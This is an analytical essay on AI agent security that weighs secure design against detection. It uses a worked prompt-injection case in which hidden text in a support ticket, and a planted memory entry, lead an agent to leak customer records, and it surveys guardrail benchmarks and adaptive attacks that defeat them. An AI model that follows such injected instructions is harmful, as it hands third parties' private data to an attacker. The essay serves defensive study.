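# Detection and Secure Design in AI Agent Security: Does Detection Limit the Damage When Prevention Fails?

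## The two approaches and the claim that joins them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, databases, code execution or web requests. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and run servers, and much of that work involves reading text from strangers. This exposes agents to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or message, and an agent that reads them follows them as if they came from its user. Because the agent acts with its own credentials, the attacker gains some of its powers without stealing a password.

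Security teams respond with secure design and detection engineering. Secure design means building a system so that harmful actions are impossible or tightly limited, whatever the agent tries. Detection engineering means designing, testing and maintaining the rules and models that turn activity records into useful alerts. Many practitioners argue that preventive measures will sometimes fail, and that detection then limits the damage by shortening the time an intruder or misbehaving agent goes unstopped. Dehghantanha (2026) makes this argument in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents and defenses against them: "Monitoring and response reduce blast radius and dwell time."

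### One injected ticket

A customer-support agent that reads incoming tickets, queries a customer database and sends email is exposed to untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate with the outside world. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". McKerchar argues in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that the combination is usually necessary for a useful agent rather than a configuration mistake. That seems right here, since a support agent could hardly do its job if it lacked any of the three.

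An attacker opens a ticket about a late refund. Below the complaint, the attacker uses white text on a white background to tell the agent to look up everyone who ordered this month and put their names, addresses and phone numbers in its reply.

A guardrail is the first defense that could stop this. Guardrails are filters or classifiers that check a model's inputs, outputs or proposed actions and block those they classify as unsafe. One that checks tickets before the model reads them might detect text addressed to an AI. But the attacker can reword the note and try again just by submitting another ticket, and McKerchar interprets the published tests as showing that attackers who adapt in this way reliably get through.

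If the ticket passes, the model proposes a database query. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools, data and credentials its task needs, matters at this step. If the agent's credential opens only the record of the customer who filed the ticket, a query for everyone else's records fails even though the note fooled the model. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, recommend limiting each query in this way to what the user could already see, before any result reaches the model.

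Suppose instead that the credential gives access to the whole table. The agent then has a month of customer records when it drafts its reply. Egress control, which restricts where a system may send data over the network, would stop the agent from posting those records to an unfamiliar server. It does much less here because the attacker filed the ticket and the agent's job is to answer whoever filed it, so any list of permitted recipients would have to include the attacker. A guardrail on outgoing mail might still flag several hundred phone numbers in a message about a refund.

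Guardrails, least privilege and egress control are preventive controls, which stop an action before it takes effect. Detection works on telemetry, the records of activity such as tool calls, network connections and credential use. The oversized query leaves one line in the database log, among thousands of lines for queries that each fetched a single customer's record. An alert set to fire when the agent reads more than twenty records for one ticket would flag that query, perhaps a few seconds before the email is sent.

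### Dwell time, exposure time and blast radius

A person can't do anything in those few seconds, so this example uses a slower version of the attack. The hidden note contains instructions for the agent to save an entry in its long-term memory, and the entry contains instructions to send the attacker a copy of each later customer's record. McKerchar compares such an entry to a backdoor that loads every session. In this example, no preventive control stops the attack.

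The injection compromises the agent at 9:00, and an alert fires at 9:04. The analyst on duty has a long queue, opens the alert in the early afternoon and revokes the agent's mail credential at 13:10. Dwell time, the time from compromise to detection, is four minutes. Exposure time, the time from compromise to containment, is dwell time plus response time, which here comes to 250 minutes. Containment means action that stops further harm, such as revoking credentials or shutting an agent down. Because the agent handles one ticket a minute, the attacker collects about 250 records before containment.

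A perfect detector that fired at 9:00 would have saved four of those records if the analyst had been just as slow, whereas revoking the credential ten minutes after the original alert would have saved 236. A team that tracked only dwell time would have concluded that it did very well that morning. Dehghantanha proposes Time-to-Contain as a metric for agents and suggests that teams measure it in drills. Rittenhouse and Johnson use "attack surface minutes", the time a vulnerability stays exploitable before controls contain it. Both measures run until containment, so they include the time after an alert when customer records are still exposed.

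Blast radius is everything that a compromised agent or account can reach and damage. Obsidian Security (2026), a vendor of security software, argues that it should be measured by an agent's effective authority, whatever the agent's configuration suggests. For the support agent, that includes the customer table and every person who would trust an email from the company. Blast radius limits the harm an attacker can do, and exposure time affects how much of that harm occurs. On these definitions, Dehghantanha's line is slightly imprecise, because monitoring alone does not reduce the blast radius; only a response such as revoking a credential does.

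In the original version of the attack, a single email sent out all the data, so detection could not plausibly have been fast enough to limit the damage. How much detection helps therefore depends largely on whether real attacks are more like the single email or the memory entry.

### Blocking an action and raising an alert

The same detector can often either prevent an action or detect it afterward. The twenty-record rule is a preventive control if it sits in front of the database and refuses the query, but it only detects if it reads the log and messages an analyst after the query has run. McKerchar recommends starting Cedar, a policy language that can permit or deny each tool call, in log-only mode and switching to blocking once the team knows what normal traffic looks like. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, gives a sample policy that does both at once for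 Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Its settings are "Deny" and "Audit", so it refuses an agent's request to delete a workload and records the attempt.

A wrong block leaves a customer without an answer, while a wrong alert takes a few minutes of an analyst's time, so teams have a reason to block only in clear cases and send doubtful ones to a person. The system must also decide whether to block an action using only what is known at that moment, but it can raise an alert later, once several actions form a pattern. Detecting the memory attack requires such a pattern, because each copied record looks like ordinary support mail and nothing looks odd until several messages have gone to the same stranger.

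Automatic containment falls between the two approaches. Rittenhouse and Johnson describe circuit breakers that suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a human to confirm. The harmful action that trips the breaker may already have gone through, but the suspension stops later ones.

Refused requests also help defenders detect attacks. McKerchar gives the example of a company where a person must approve any new software installed for an agent. If an injected command tries to install some, the reviewer rejects the request and learns from it that someone has compromised the agent.

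### Four parts that evidence can test

"Detection limits the damage when prevention fails" runs several statements together, and some could be true while others are false. They are:

1. Preventive controls sometimes fail.
2. Detection shortens exposure time.
3. Shorter exposure time reduces damage.
4. Detection adds to prevention and cannot replace it.

Experiments in which people attack agents protected by guardrails and permission limits provide direct evidence on whether prevention fails. Whether detection shortens exposure depends on the whole organization as much as on the detector, because a sensor has to record the activity and someone has to act on the alert. People may ignore alerts when there are too many, so two error measures matter. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its alerts that are real attacks. A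 detector can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision, because harmless events vastly outnumber attacks.

The link between exposure and damage depends on how fast the attack moves relative to the defender, which a short theoretical formula can describe. The link holds for the memory entry but not for the single email. The last statement is that detection catches things that good preventive controls miss, and that a company relying on detection alone would lose more. The argument on the second point is fifty years old.

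### From audit trails to "assume breach"

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for shared computer systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They justified one of these, least privilege, mainly because it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". So from the start, secure design was partly a way to cope with failure. Their reason was that testers had broken into every general-purpose system they tried, and nobody knew how to build one without flaws.

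They also considered an early form of detection called "compromise recording". Some people had suggested that reliably recording a loss could replace more elaborate mechanisms for preventing it. Their illustration was an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can easily get at the papers but will wreck the cabinet in the process, and its next user will notice. They thought computers couldn't guarantee such evidence, because an intruder usually causes no physical damage, and a clever one can undo the logical damage and alter the internal records. They still allowed that the approach "may be a useful strategy", for example when an army learns that the enemy has read its plan and can write a new one. Similarly, a company that detects a theft can replace a stolen credential, but it can't undo the exposure of its customers' home addresses.

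Five years later, James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) examined recording in detail. It grew out of a contract to improve a customer's audit trails, which came from accounting data and went mostly to data-processing staff instead of the people responsible for security. The report argues that better access control makes audit more necessary, because once a system refuses everything unauthorized, audit records become virtually the only way to catch use that is "authorized but excessive".

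James P. Anderson Co. ranked internal intruders by how hard they are to detect. A masquerader, who uses someone else's account, is the easiest to detect because they produce extra activity at odd hours or in odd volumes. A legitimate user who misuses their own access is harder to detect, and nobody would notice one who took two extra records. A clandestine user is the hardest to detect because they take control of the machine below the level where it keeps records. The company proposed that each major component keep its own audit trail, so that an intruder would have to subvert all of them.

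The injected support agent best fits the description of the legitimate user. It has a valid credential and approved tools, and only its purpose has changed. Dehghantanha advises keeping logs on a separate machine, in a form that the agent can't modify, which also resembles the 1980 remedy.

In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning turned these ideas into a general model of intrusion detection. She hypothesized that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using it abnormally. A monitor could therefore build a statistical profile of each user's normal behavior and flag departures from it, without knowing in advance which flaw an attacker would use. Vendors who sell "behavioral" detection for AI agents today rely on much the same hypothesis. In *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection* (1988), Lunt described auditing as "the last line of defense", because nobody could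 close every loophole and no technology could stop legitimate users from abusing their authority.

This outlook was later called "assume breach". In December 2010, Fox News reported a speech by Debora Plunkett, who led the defensive side of the US National Security Agency. She said the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in". She also warned that the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed, which is a problem for anyone relying on detection.

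Microsoft made the phrase into a program. It describes treating applications, services, identities and networks as already compromised, while full-time attack teams test whether the company's defenders notice them. iTnews' *At Microsoft, red and blue hacker teams battle to control infrastructure* quoted a manager there, Walton, who had realized that most of the money was going into preventing breaches and wanted shorter average times to detection and recovery. Microsoft's *Lessons Learned* gives the aim as containing a breach "before the attacker can do damage or steal data". That assumes some time passes between entry and harm. It does when an intruder must first explore a network, but a support agent compromised by prompt injection already has access to the data.

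McKerchar now applies "assume breach" to the language model itself, assuming that an attacker will take over the model and putting the controls outside it. Most of the seven recommended measures restrict the agent, for instance by isolating its process, hiding credentials from it or requiring human approval for irreversible actions. The measures also include detection, through network monitoring and endpoint tools that monitor what programs do on a machine. "Assume breach" is therefore compatible with putting prevention first, as long as the controls prevent the harmful action without relying on preventing the injection.

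### Who puts which first

Podala Narasimha, an independent researcher, offers a clear example of putting design first. The paper argues that the model is not a security boundary, so every control must hold even if an attacker has full command of the agent. Its network policy therefore denies all outgoing traffic by default. The paper reports no measurements of how well this works. Rittenhouse and Johnson reach a similar position ("The model is never the control") and describe default-deny at each tool call as the most critical pattern in agent security. Rittenhouse oversees some of the security products that AWS sells. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* draws on six months of assessments by the company's own attack team, which found that people routinely subvert guardrails written as prompts. The team recommends access control, sandboxing, egress limits and better handling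 of secrets. Obsidian Security, another vendor, also prefers blocking, arguing that logging a dangerous action after the fact cannot stop it.

On the other side, Carignan (2026) argues in *When Guardrails Break* that guardrails and least privilege are necessary but insufficient, and that behavioral detection with automatic containment is the urgent need. Carignan is an executive at Darktrace, which sells such detection and containment. The reasoning is better than the sales interest might suggest, and it resembles the 1980 argument: permission to use a tool doesn't make every use of it appropriate, and a series of permitted steps can amount to theft. Carignan also concedes that false alarms wear analysts down and that a badly chosen automatic response can do more damage than the original incident. Carignan's colleague Kellie Regan went further in November 2026, conceding that detection and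 investigation only matter if action follows quickly.

McKerchar, who works for Sophos, a seller of endpoint and network detection, wants both restriction and monitoring because "restriction alone misses novel paths, and monitoring alone detects too late". Dehghantanha, who writes from a university, also holds that no single control is enough. Hardly anyone in this debate denies that preventive controls fail or proposes doing without them. People disagree about the middle of the claim, which is whether an alert about an agent can lead to containment soon enough to prevent much of the damage.

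## What theory predicts about attack time, response time and false alarms

Most theories of detection start from a race between an attacker and a defender. Schwartau (1998) expressed this race as a formula in *Time-based security explained*. Schwartau later said in Times Higher Education that the idea of measuring computer security in time came from a discussion with a companion in Warsaw, while they waited five hours for their hosts.

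Protection time, P, is how long a defense holds an attacker up. Detection time, D, is how long the defender takes to notice the attack, and reaction time, R, is how long the defender then takes to stop it. The defender avoids harm if

P > D + R

A bank vault works on this principle. Its makers know roughly how long a torch takes to cut through the wall, and the bank needs guards who arrive sooner. Schwartau thought computer networks had no equivalent figure, because nobody could say how long a firewall would hold. The cautious assumption was therefore P = 0, in which case security depends only on D + R, the exposure time.

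In Schwartau's example, a company's detector spots any known attack in ten seconds. Notifying the person on duty takes two minutes, that person needs five minutes to reach a keyboard, and the repair takes two more, so an intruder has 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Schwartau chose five minutes to go easy on lecture audiences, and the delay would be longer if the person were at lunch, on a flight or away for the weekend. Schwartau considered reaction the most critical part of security and completely overlooked, and advised companies to agree in advance which response follows which alarm, so that an administrator doesn't have to look for a manager during an attack.

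The formula works only if the attacker's time and the defender's time are measured from the same moment. Time that an attacker spends before anyone could notice doesn't count as protection. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, a training module on guarding nuclear material, illustrates this with an exercise. Raiders climb over a fence from a ladder on a truck, blast through two doors, take two containers and leave, all in 155 seconds. The guards need 140 seconds from the alarm, which would be enough if the alarm sounded when the raid began. But the ladder avoids the sensors on the fence, so the first likely alarm comes at the building's door. Once the raiders are through that door, they need only 100 seconds more.

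The exercise then adds cameras, an extra door and restraints over the containers. The raid now takes 240 seconds, with 160 left after the raiders enter the building, so the same guards arrive in time. Cutting the restraints accounts for all 60 seconds added after entry. The cameras also help by letting an operator quickly confirm that the alarm is real.

The same reasoning applies to an AI agent. An attacker might spend a week learning to get past a guardrail, but that week gives the defender no extra time to respond if nobody watches the failed attempts. If a cap limits how fast the agent can read customer records, all of the delay it causes gives the defender time to detect and respond, because it comes after the first suspicious query.

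### How much a late response costs

Schwartau's inequality gives only a yes or a no, whereas thefts of data are often partial. Start the clock at compromise, and let P be the time before the theft begins, v the number of records taken per minute and N the number within reach. Then

records lost = v × (D + R − P)

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of N.

Suppose the support agent can reach 50,000 records. An attacker who takes it over needs 10 minutes to find the right table and then copies 1,000 records a minute. If detection and response together take 45 minutes, the attacker copies records for 35 of them and the company loses 35,000 records. If they take 12 minutes, it loses 2,000, and if they take 8, it loses none.

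| Exposure time (D + R) | Lost at 1,000 a minute | Lost at 100 a minute | Lost if one call exports everything at minute 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 minutes | 2,000 | 200 | 50,000 |
| 45 minutes | 35,000 | 3,500 | 50,000 |
| 4 hours | 50,000 | 23,000 | 50,000 |

If an attacker steals 1,000 records a minute, a faster response reduces the loss only between the tenth minute and the sixtieth, when each minute gained saves 1,000 records. A company that cut its exposure time from ten days to two hours would save no records, because the theft would have finished after one hour. So even if detection shortens exposure and shorter exposure generally reduces damage, a particular company may gain nothing from a large improvement.

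A limit of 100 records a minute cuts the 45-minute loss from 35,000 records to 3,500. It also stretches the theft from 50 minutes to more than eight hours, which gives a slow team time to detect it and save some of the records. Secure design of this kind makes faster detection less valuable to a team that already stops attacks within 45 minutes, but more valuable to one that takes four hours. Stopping the attack after 12 minutes instead of 45 saves 33,000 records without the limit and only 3,300 with it. Stopping it after 45 minutes instead of four hours saves 15,000 without the limit and 19,500 with it.

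The last column shows the case where detection can't limit the damage. As with the single email in the ticket attack, a later alert saves none of the records, although it may prevent a second theft. A better detector wouldn't change this unless it could block the call. The company has to remove the bulk export or require a person to approve it, which restores the delay.

Average exposure times can give misleading estimates of loss. For example, a team might contain nine out of ten incidents in 5 minutes and the tenth in 75 minutes. An estimate based on its average time of 12 minutes would be 2,000 records lost per incident, and one based on its median of 5 minutes would be zero. The actual average loss is 5,000 records per incident, all of it from the slow incident.

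The calculation also assumes that records are stolen at a steady rate and are equally valuable. A thief who takes the most valuable records first does more of the damage early, so a response at 12 minutes would prevent less damage than the table suggests. Schwartau called the method "not a panacea" and acknowledged that it needs separate measurements for stolen, altered and unavailable data.

### Layers that fail together

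Few companies rely on one control, and the usual argument for having several is that their failure rates multiply. Suppose a guardrail misses 10% of attacks, permission limits fail to stop 20% and monitoring misses 10%. If these failures are independent, meaning that getting past one control doesn't change an attack's chance of getting past the others, then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002, so one attack in 500 succeeds.

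Suppose that a shared weakness defeats all three controls in 5% of attacks. Slightly more than 5% of attacks then get past all three, because a few others evade each control separately. Testing the controls separately wouldn't reveal the problem, since each could still have the same miss rate as before. Improving the guardrail would hardly help, and neither would adding a fourth control with the same weakness. A fourth control without that weakness would reduce the share of attacks that succeed to about 1%, even if it missed 20% of attacks.

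An agent's controls may share weaknesses. A guardrail and a monitor built on the same language model may both misread the same text. An attacker who gets an administrator's password may be able to widen the agent's permissions and switch off its logs, though the separate audit trails that James P. Anderson Co. proposed would make the logs harder to switch off. Engineers can sometimes justify assuming that parts that wear out at random fail independently, but this assumption is much harder to justify for controls under attack, because attackers choose their methods and would prefer one that defeats several controls at once.

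The 10% miss rate for monitoring should include every attack that monitoring fails to stop in time. Oak Ridge National Laboratory rates the defense at each step of a raid by its weakest part, whether that is detecting the intruders, confirming the alarm, reaching them or overpowering them. In its exercise, the door with the excellent sensor scores "very low" when the guards arrive too late. Suppose the agent's monitor raises an alert in 90% of attacks, but people contain only half of those in time. Monitoring then fails in 55% of attacks, and the total rises from 0.2% to 1.1% even if every failure is independent.

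The laboratory scores a whole raid by its best single step and gives no credit for the rest. This is cruder than multiplying, but safer when failures overlap, because three controls together should do at least as well as the best of them. In the example, this method guarantees only that no more than 10% of attacks succeed. The true figure could be as low as 0.2%, depending on how much the failures overlap.

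### Rare attacks and false alarms

Monitoring has to find attacks among a great deal of ordinary activity. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows how much this limits detection. Its example is an office with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million audit records a day. It assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate, the proportion of records that are malicious, is 20 in a million.

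With the same numbers, about 20 of a million agent actions a day would be malicious. A detector with a recall of 99% (it flags 99% of malicious actions) and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 20 malicious actions and about 1,000 harmless ones. Roughly 20 of its 1,020 alerts would be real, so its precision would be about 2%. Most people expect much higher precision from a detector that is right at least 99% of the time on both malicious and harmless actions, because they ignore how rare attacks are. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy, and Axelsson admitted being surprised by it too.

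The required false positive rate follows from Bayes' theorem. With b for the base rate, t for recall and f for the false positive rate,

precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

Precision is 50% when true and false alerts are equally common, so bt = (1 − b)f, and

f = bt / (1 − b) = 0.00002 × 0.99 / 0.99998 ≈ 0.00002

The detector can raise at most about one false alert per 50,000 harmless actions, a rate 50 times lower than 0.1%. A precision of 90% would require a rate nine times lower still, about one in 450,000.

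Better recall can't make up the difference, because going from 99% to 100% adds only one true alert every five days. Axelsson calculated that with one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, a detector that catches every malicious record has a precision of 66%, and one that catches only 70% of them still reaches 58%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits intrusion detection more than the ability to recognize attacks.

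Even a precision of 50% may be too low. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms and turned to studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most operators would completely lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time.

False alarms also lengthen response time. If an analyst spends five minutes on each alert, 1,020 alerts a day take 85 hours of work. Suppose one analyst starts the day with an empty queue. After an hour, about 42 alerts have come in and the analyst has dealt with 12, so a real alert arriving at that point waits two and a half hours. By the time the analyst reaches it, the attacker from the earlier example has all 50,000 records.

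Automatic containment would remove the wait, but at 2% precision it would suspend the agent about a thousand times a day on false alarms. I don't think the need to stop fast attacks outweighs the harm from false alarms in general, or the reverse. A reasonable compromise may be a milder automatic response, such as slowing the agent to 100 records a minute until someone reviews the alert. This would bother few customers if the alert were false.

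Defenders can also raise precision by applying the detector to fewer actions. Suppose that only 10,000 of the million actions access private data after the agent has read a stranger's text, and that all 20 malicious actions are among them. Running the same detector on only those actions would produce about 20 true alerts and 10 false ones, a precision of 66%. This assumes that the false positive rate stays at 0.1%, which is optimistic because harmless actions in that group probably look more suspicious than average.

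Attacks usually involve several actions, which also helps the defender. The 20 malicious actions belong to two attacks, and a defender needs to catch only one action from each. A strict detector with 30% recall would flag at least one of ten actions in 97% of attacks, if its misses were independent. So when attacks have many steps, teams can give up a lot of recall for fewer false alarms. They can't do this with the single export call, and in longer attacks the flag may come late.

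Waiting for more evidence has a similar drawback. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is expensive when most are false, and ignoring signals, which makes the detection system useless. For the support agent, each minute of waiting after the theft begins means another 1,000 stolen records.

Axelsson compared the required rates with the few published tests of the time. Detectors that looked for unusual behavior had false positive rates at least ten times too high. Some that looked for known attacks came close to the required rates. But in the largest test, run for the US military research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. Those detectors are now obsolete, but the arithmetic applies to any successor. The weakest part of the arithmetic is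 the base rate, which was an educated guess. Axelsson also cautioned that proving that detection can't meet the standard would take as much work as proving that it can.

### Attackers who weigh the risk

The calculations so far treat the number of attacks as given. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2005) assumes instead that hackers respond to the chance of punishment. It concludes that an intrusion detection system benefits a firm only if its detection rate exceeds a critical value, which depends on what hackers gain and risk. Below that value, the firm can be worse off with the system than without one. The paper attributes the benefit to deterrence rather than to improved detection alone.

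An earlier conference paper, *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002), describes such a model as a game between a firm and its users, some of them dishonest. A dishonest user decides whether to hack, and the firm decides whose activity to investigate by hand, at a fixed cost each time. If an investigation uncovers an intrusion, the hacker pays a penalty and the firm recovers part of the damage. A detection system lets the firm concentrate on users who set off an alarm, when it could otherwise only investigate users at random.

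Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu (2007), in *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*, use a simpler version of this game, in which the critical detection rate is the hacker's benefit divided by the penalty. In their sample numbers the benefit is 8 and the penalty is 10, so the system must detect at least 80% of intrusions. An investigation costs 2, an intrusion does 100 of damage, and the firm can recover half of it. Their formulas then give these results:

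- With no detection system, 4% of users hack.
- With a system that detects 80% of intrusions, 3.2% hack.
- With a system that detects 60%, 6.25% hack.

The last result occurs because a 60% chance of an alarm doesn't deter these hackers, so the firm must also investigate some users who set off no alarm. The lack of an alarm is mild evidence of innocence, which makes those investigations less likely to find anything. They are worth their cost only when hacking is more common, so hacking rises until it reaches that level.

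A higher detection rate can also increase hacking. Setting the sample system to detect 90% raises hacking to 3.6%, because the false positive rate climbs from 64% to 81% and alarms become less informative. These rates are terrible and the sample numbers only illustrate the mechanism, but the lesson about false alarms agrees with Axelsson's. In their 2002 paper, Cavusoglu and colleagues found that among firms that benefit from detection, reducing false positives adds more value than an equal improvement in the detection rate. They also found that firms with more to lose gain most from a good system and suffer most when a system encourages hacking. According to the 2005 paper, a firm that tunes its system optimally is never worse off.

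Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu studied what happens when a firm adds a firewall, which blocks some outside users before they get in, to a detection system. If the settings are poorly chosen, using both can be worse than using only one, even when each would help on its own. The detection system deters hacking, which makes it more attractive to let outsiders in, and the firewall then costs the firm more in lost business from rejected customers and partners than it saves by preventing attacks.

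This conflict disappears when the firm tunes both. They complement each other if the firm would otherwise have refused outside access, and partly replace each other if it would have allowed access anyway. The best firewall setting also becomes more permissive once detection is in place. In the paper's example, the firewall blocks 49% of illegitimate outside users, down from 55%, and wrongly blocks 9.5% of legitimate ones, down from 13.4%. Detection therefore lets a firm loosen a preventive control and turn away fewer legitimate users, a benefit that the loss calculation leaves out.

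These models depend heavily on the penalty, and Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu concede that detection is worth less where punishment is hard to enforce. An attacker who sends a support agent a malicious ticket from an anonymous address, perhaps from another country, is unlikely to be punished. If the expected penalty is smaller than the benefit, no detection rate is high enough to deter the attacker. The 2002 paper also assumes that a hacker's benefit is fixed, on the grounds that hackers mostly wanted attention, approval or a challenge, but a thief's benefit grows with each record stolen.

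A more important omission for the question of damage is time, which enters these models only as part of the fixed share of damage that the firm recovers after finding an intrusion. In the support agent example, that share is 96% if the firm contains the attack after 12 minutes, 30% after 45 minutes, and zero if the attacker exports the data in one call. In these models, a firm that can recover nothing has no reason to investigate, so a detection system is worthless to it. Even a theory built around deterrence therefore leads to the same conclusion about attacks that finish before anyone can respond.

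### Repeated takeovers

Some attackers want to keep control of a system for as long as possible. In *FlipIt* (2012), van Dijk, Juels and colleagues modeled this as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any moment by making a move, which has a cost. Neither sees the other's moves, so the defender learns that the attacker had control only by moving to take it back. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving.

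If the defender resets the system at regular intervals and the attacker strikes at random moments, each takeover lasts half an interval on average. If a takeover costs the attacker as much as an hour of control is worth, attacking is a losing proposition when resets come more often than every two hours. Van Dijk and colleagues show that a defender who resets often enough can make the attacker give up, provided that resets cost much less than the attacker's moves. They recommend making resets cheap, for example by running software on virtual machines that a company can easily rebuild from a clean copy.

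Regular resets work poorly if the attacker can find out when the last one happened, because the attacker can then strike just after it. The defender does better with random intervals. Monitoring also helps in the game, because any information about the opponent's moves helps a player time their own.

A company could apply this to the support agent by wiping its memory and replacing its credentials every 30 minutes. The theft starts 10 minutes after a takeover, so a takeover at a random moment would expose about 6,700 records on average and 20,000 at most, compared with 35,000 for the team that takes 45 minutes to respond. Frequent resets can limit exposure time even when nobody notices the attack.

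After a reset, the attacker can send another ticket with almost no effort. An attacker who does this every time, and resumes copying from the same place, has all 50,000 records after 80 minutes, compared with 60 minutes without resets. The company would still need an alert to find and close the hole.

FlipIt also rewards players for time in control. Van Dijk and colleagues say that it suits attackers who want lasting control rather than a single success, so it is a poor fit for a one-time theft of customer records. The basic game has only one resource, but *FlipThem* extends it to several.

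*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) combines FlipIt with Schwartau's protection, detection and reaction times. In this model, the defender checks the system at regular intervals and resets it only after finding an attack. If the checks are frequent enough, the attacker's average time in control per attack is half the interval between checks, plus detection time, plus reaction time. For example, if an attack comes every 30 days, the defender checks every 10 days, and detection and reaction take a day each, the attacker has control for an average of 7 days out of 30. Checking every 4 days reduces this average to 4 days.

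Unlike in Schwartau's model, protection time doesn't appear in that result, because Farhang and Grossklags assume that a defender can't detect an attack until it has succeeded. A slower break-in therefore gives the defender no extra chance to react. Whether that assumption holds depends on the stage of the attack. Prompt injection can take over an agent in the time the agent takes to read a ticket, so the defender has little chance to detect the takeover in progress. The ten minutes that follow, while the agent looks for the customer table, are closer to Schwartau's model, in which the defender can detect and stop an attack before it succeeds.

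Farhang and Grossklags leave out attacks that the defender never detects, which makes their results optimistic. They also looked for real values of the three times in a public database of security incidents. Of 1,795 cases of hacking or malware, only five gave an exact time between the compromise and the theft of data. For nearly all the others, nobody could tell from the database whether a faster response would have come in time.

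## Experiments on preventive controls for AI agents

Many experiments on these controls use AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and a team on the messaging platform Slack. The agent gets an ordinary task, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file, and the tools to do it. The testers also hide an instruction in the material the agent will read, telling it to do something else, such as send a colleague a malicious link. *AgentDojo* (2024) started with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, and the version in *SecOPD* (2026) has 949 pairings of a task with a hidden instruction.

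The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the injected goal. Utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks. A defense needs both a low attack success rate and high utility, because a filter that blocked every message would reduce attack success to zero but leave the agent useless. An agent can also complete the user's task and the injected goal in the same run. For example, it might pay the user's bill and also send out the attacker's link, and the user would see nothing wrong.

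An attack success rate measures only the attacks tested, and other attacks may succeed more often. Some designs also guarantee that certain actions are impossible whatever the attacker writes, because of how the system is structured. These guarantees depend on assumptions, for example that the policy is correct and that the agent can act only through the software that enforces it.

### Guardrails

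Most guardrails in these tests are small classifiers that scan each tool result before the agent reads it and remove or flag anything that resembles an injected instruction. Others use a larger language model to clean the text.

*CT0* (2026), which presents language models for cybersecurity work, shows why a low attack success rate can be misleading. Without a guard, two fixed attacks succeeded in 16 of 64 runs, and the agent completed 23 of 32 harmless tasks. A guard model called S1 cut the successful attacks to 4, but the agent then completed only 13 harmless tasks. With another guard model, S2, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 harmless tasks. A filter using a fixed set of text patterns stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 18 of 64 tasks while under attack, compared with 42 without a guard. The filter therefore prevented more of the users' work than the attacks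 did. These samples are small, and the difference between 22 and 23 tasks is not meaningful.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) compared ten defenses on several models. A classifier called PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks on every model. But PIGuard and a similar classifier, ProtectAI, also cut completion of harmless tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed text that the agent needed. Some attacks got past PIGuard once they adapted to the defense. On GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defense, 33.4% with a filter called DataFilter, 28.0% with PIGuard and 15.4% with ProtectAI. These filters reduce risk, but by much less than the standard test suggests. Adaptive attacks have defeated many published guardrails.

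A low attack success rate can also reflect the model's own resistance to attacks. Ma and colleagues found that the standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defense, so every guardrail appeared highly effective on that model. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks against undefended agents in their own version of AgentDojo. None succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Standard attacks therefore no longer reveal much difference between defenses on the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero does not mean GPT-5.5 is immune, since larger tests with adaptive attacks have had some success against every leading model.

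The success of an attack also depends on how much the user leaves for the agent to decide. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by whether the user names the action and its details ("change my address to..."), names only the action ("pay the bill in this file") or leaves the action itself to what the agent reads ("do everything on my to-do list"). On GPT-4o-mini with no defense, the standard attack succeeded on 87.5% of tasks of the last kind, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two. Adaptive attacks on those open-ended tasks still succeeded about half the time against PIGuard, DataFilter and ProtectAI. A filter that looks for instructions in data can't do much when the data is supposed to contain instructions, as in a task like "deal with this ticket".

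*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, gives a reason to expect these failures. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop SQL injection completely by sending the command and the text to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

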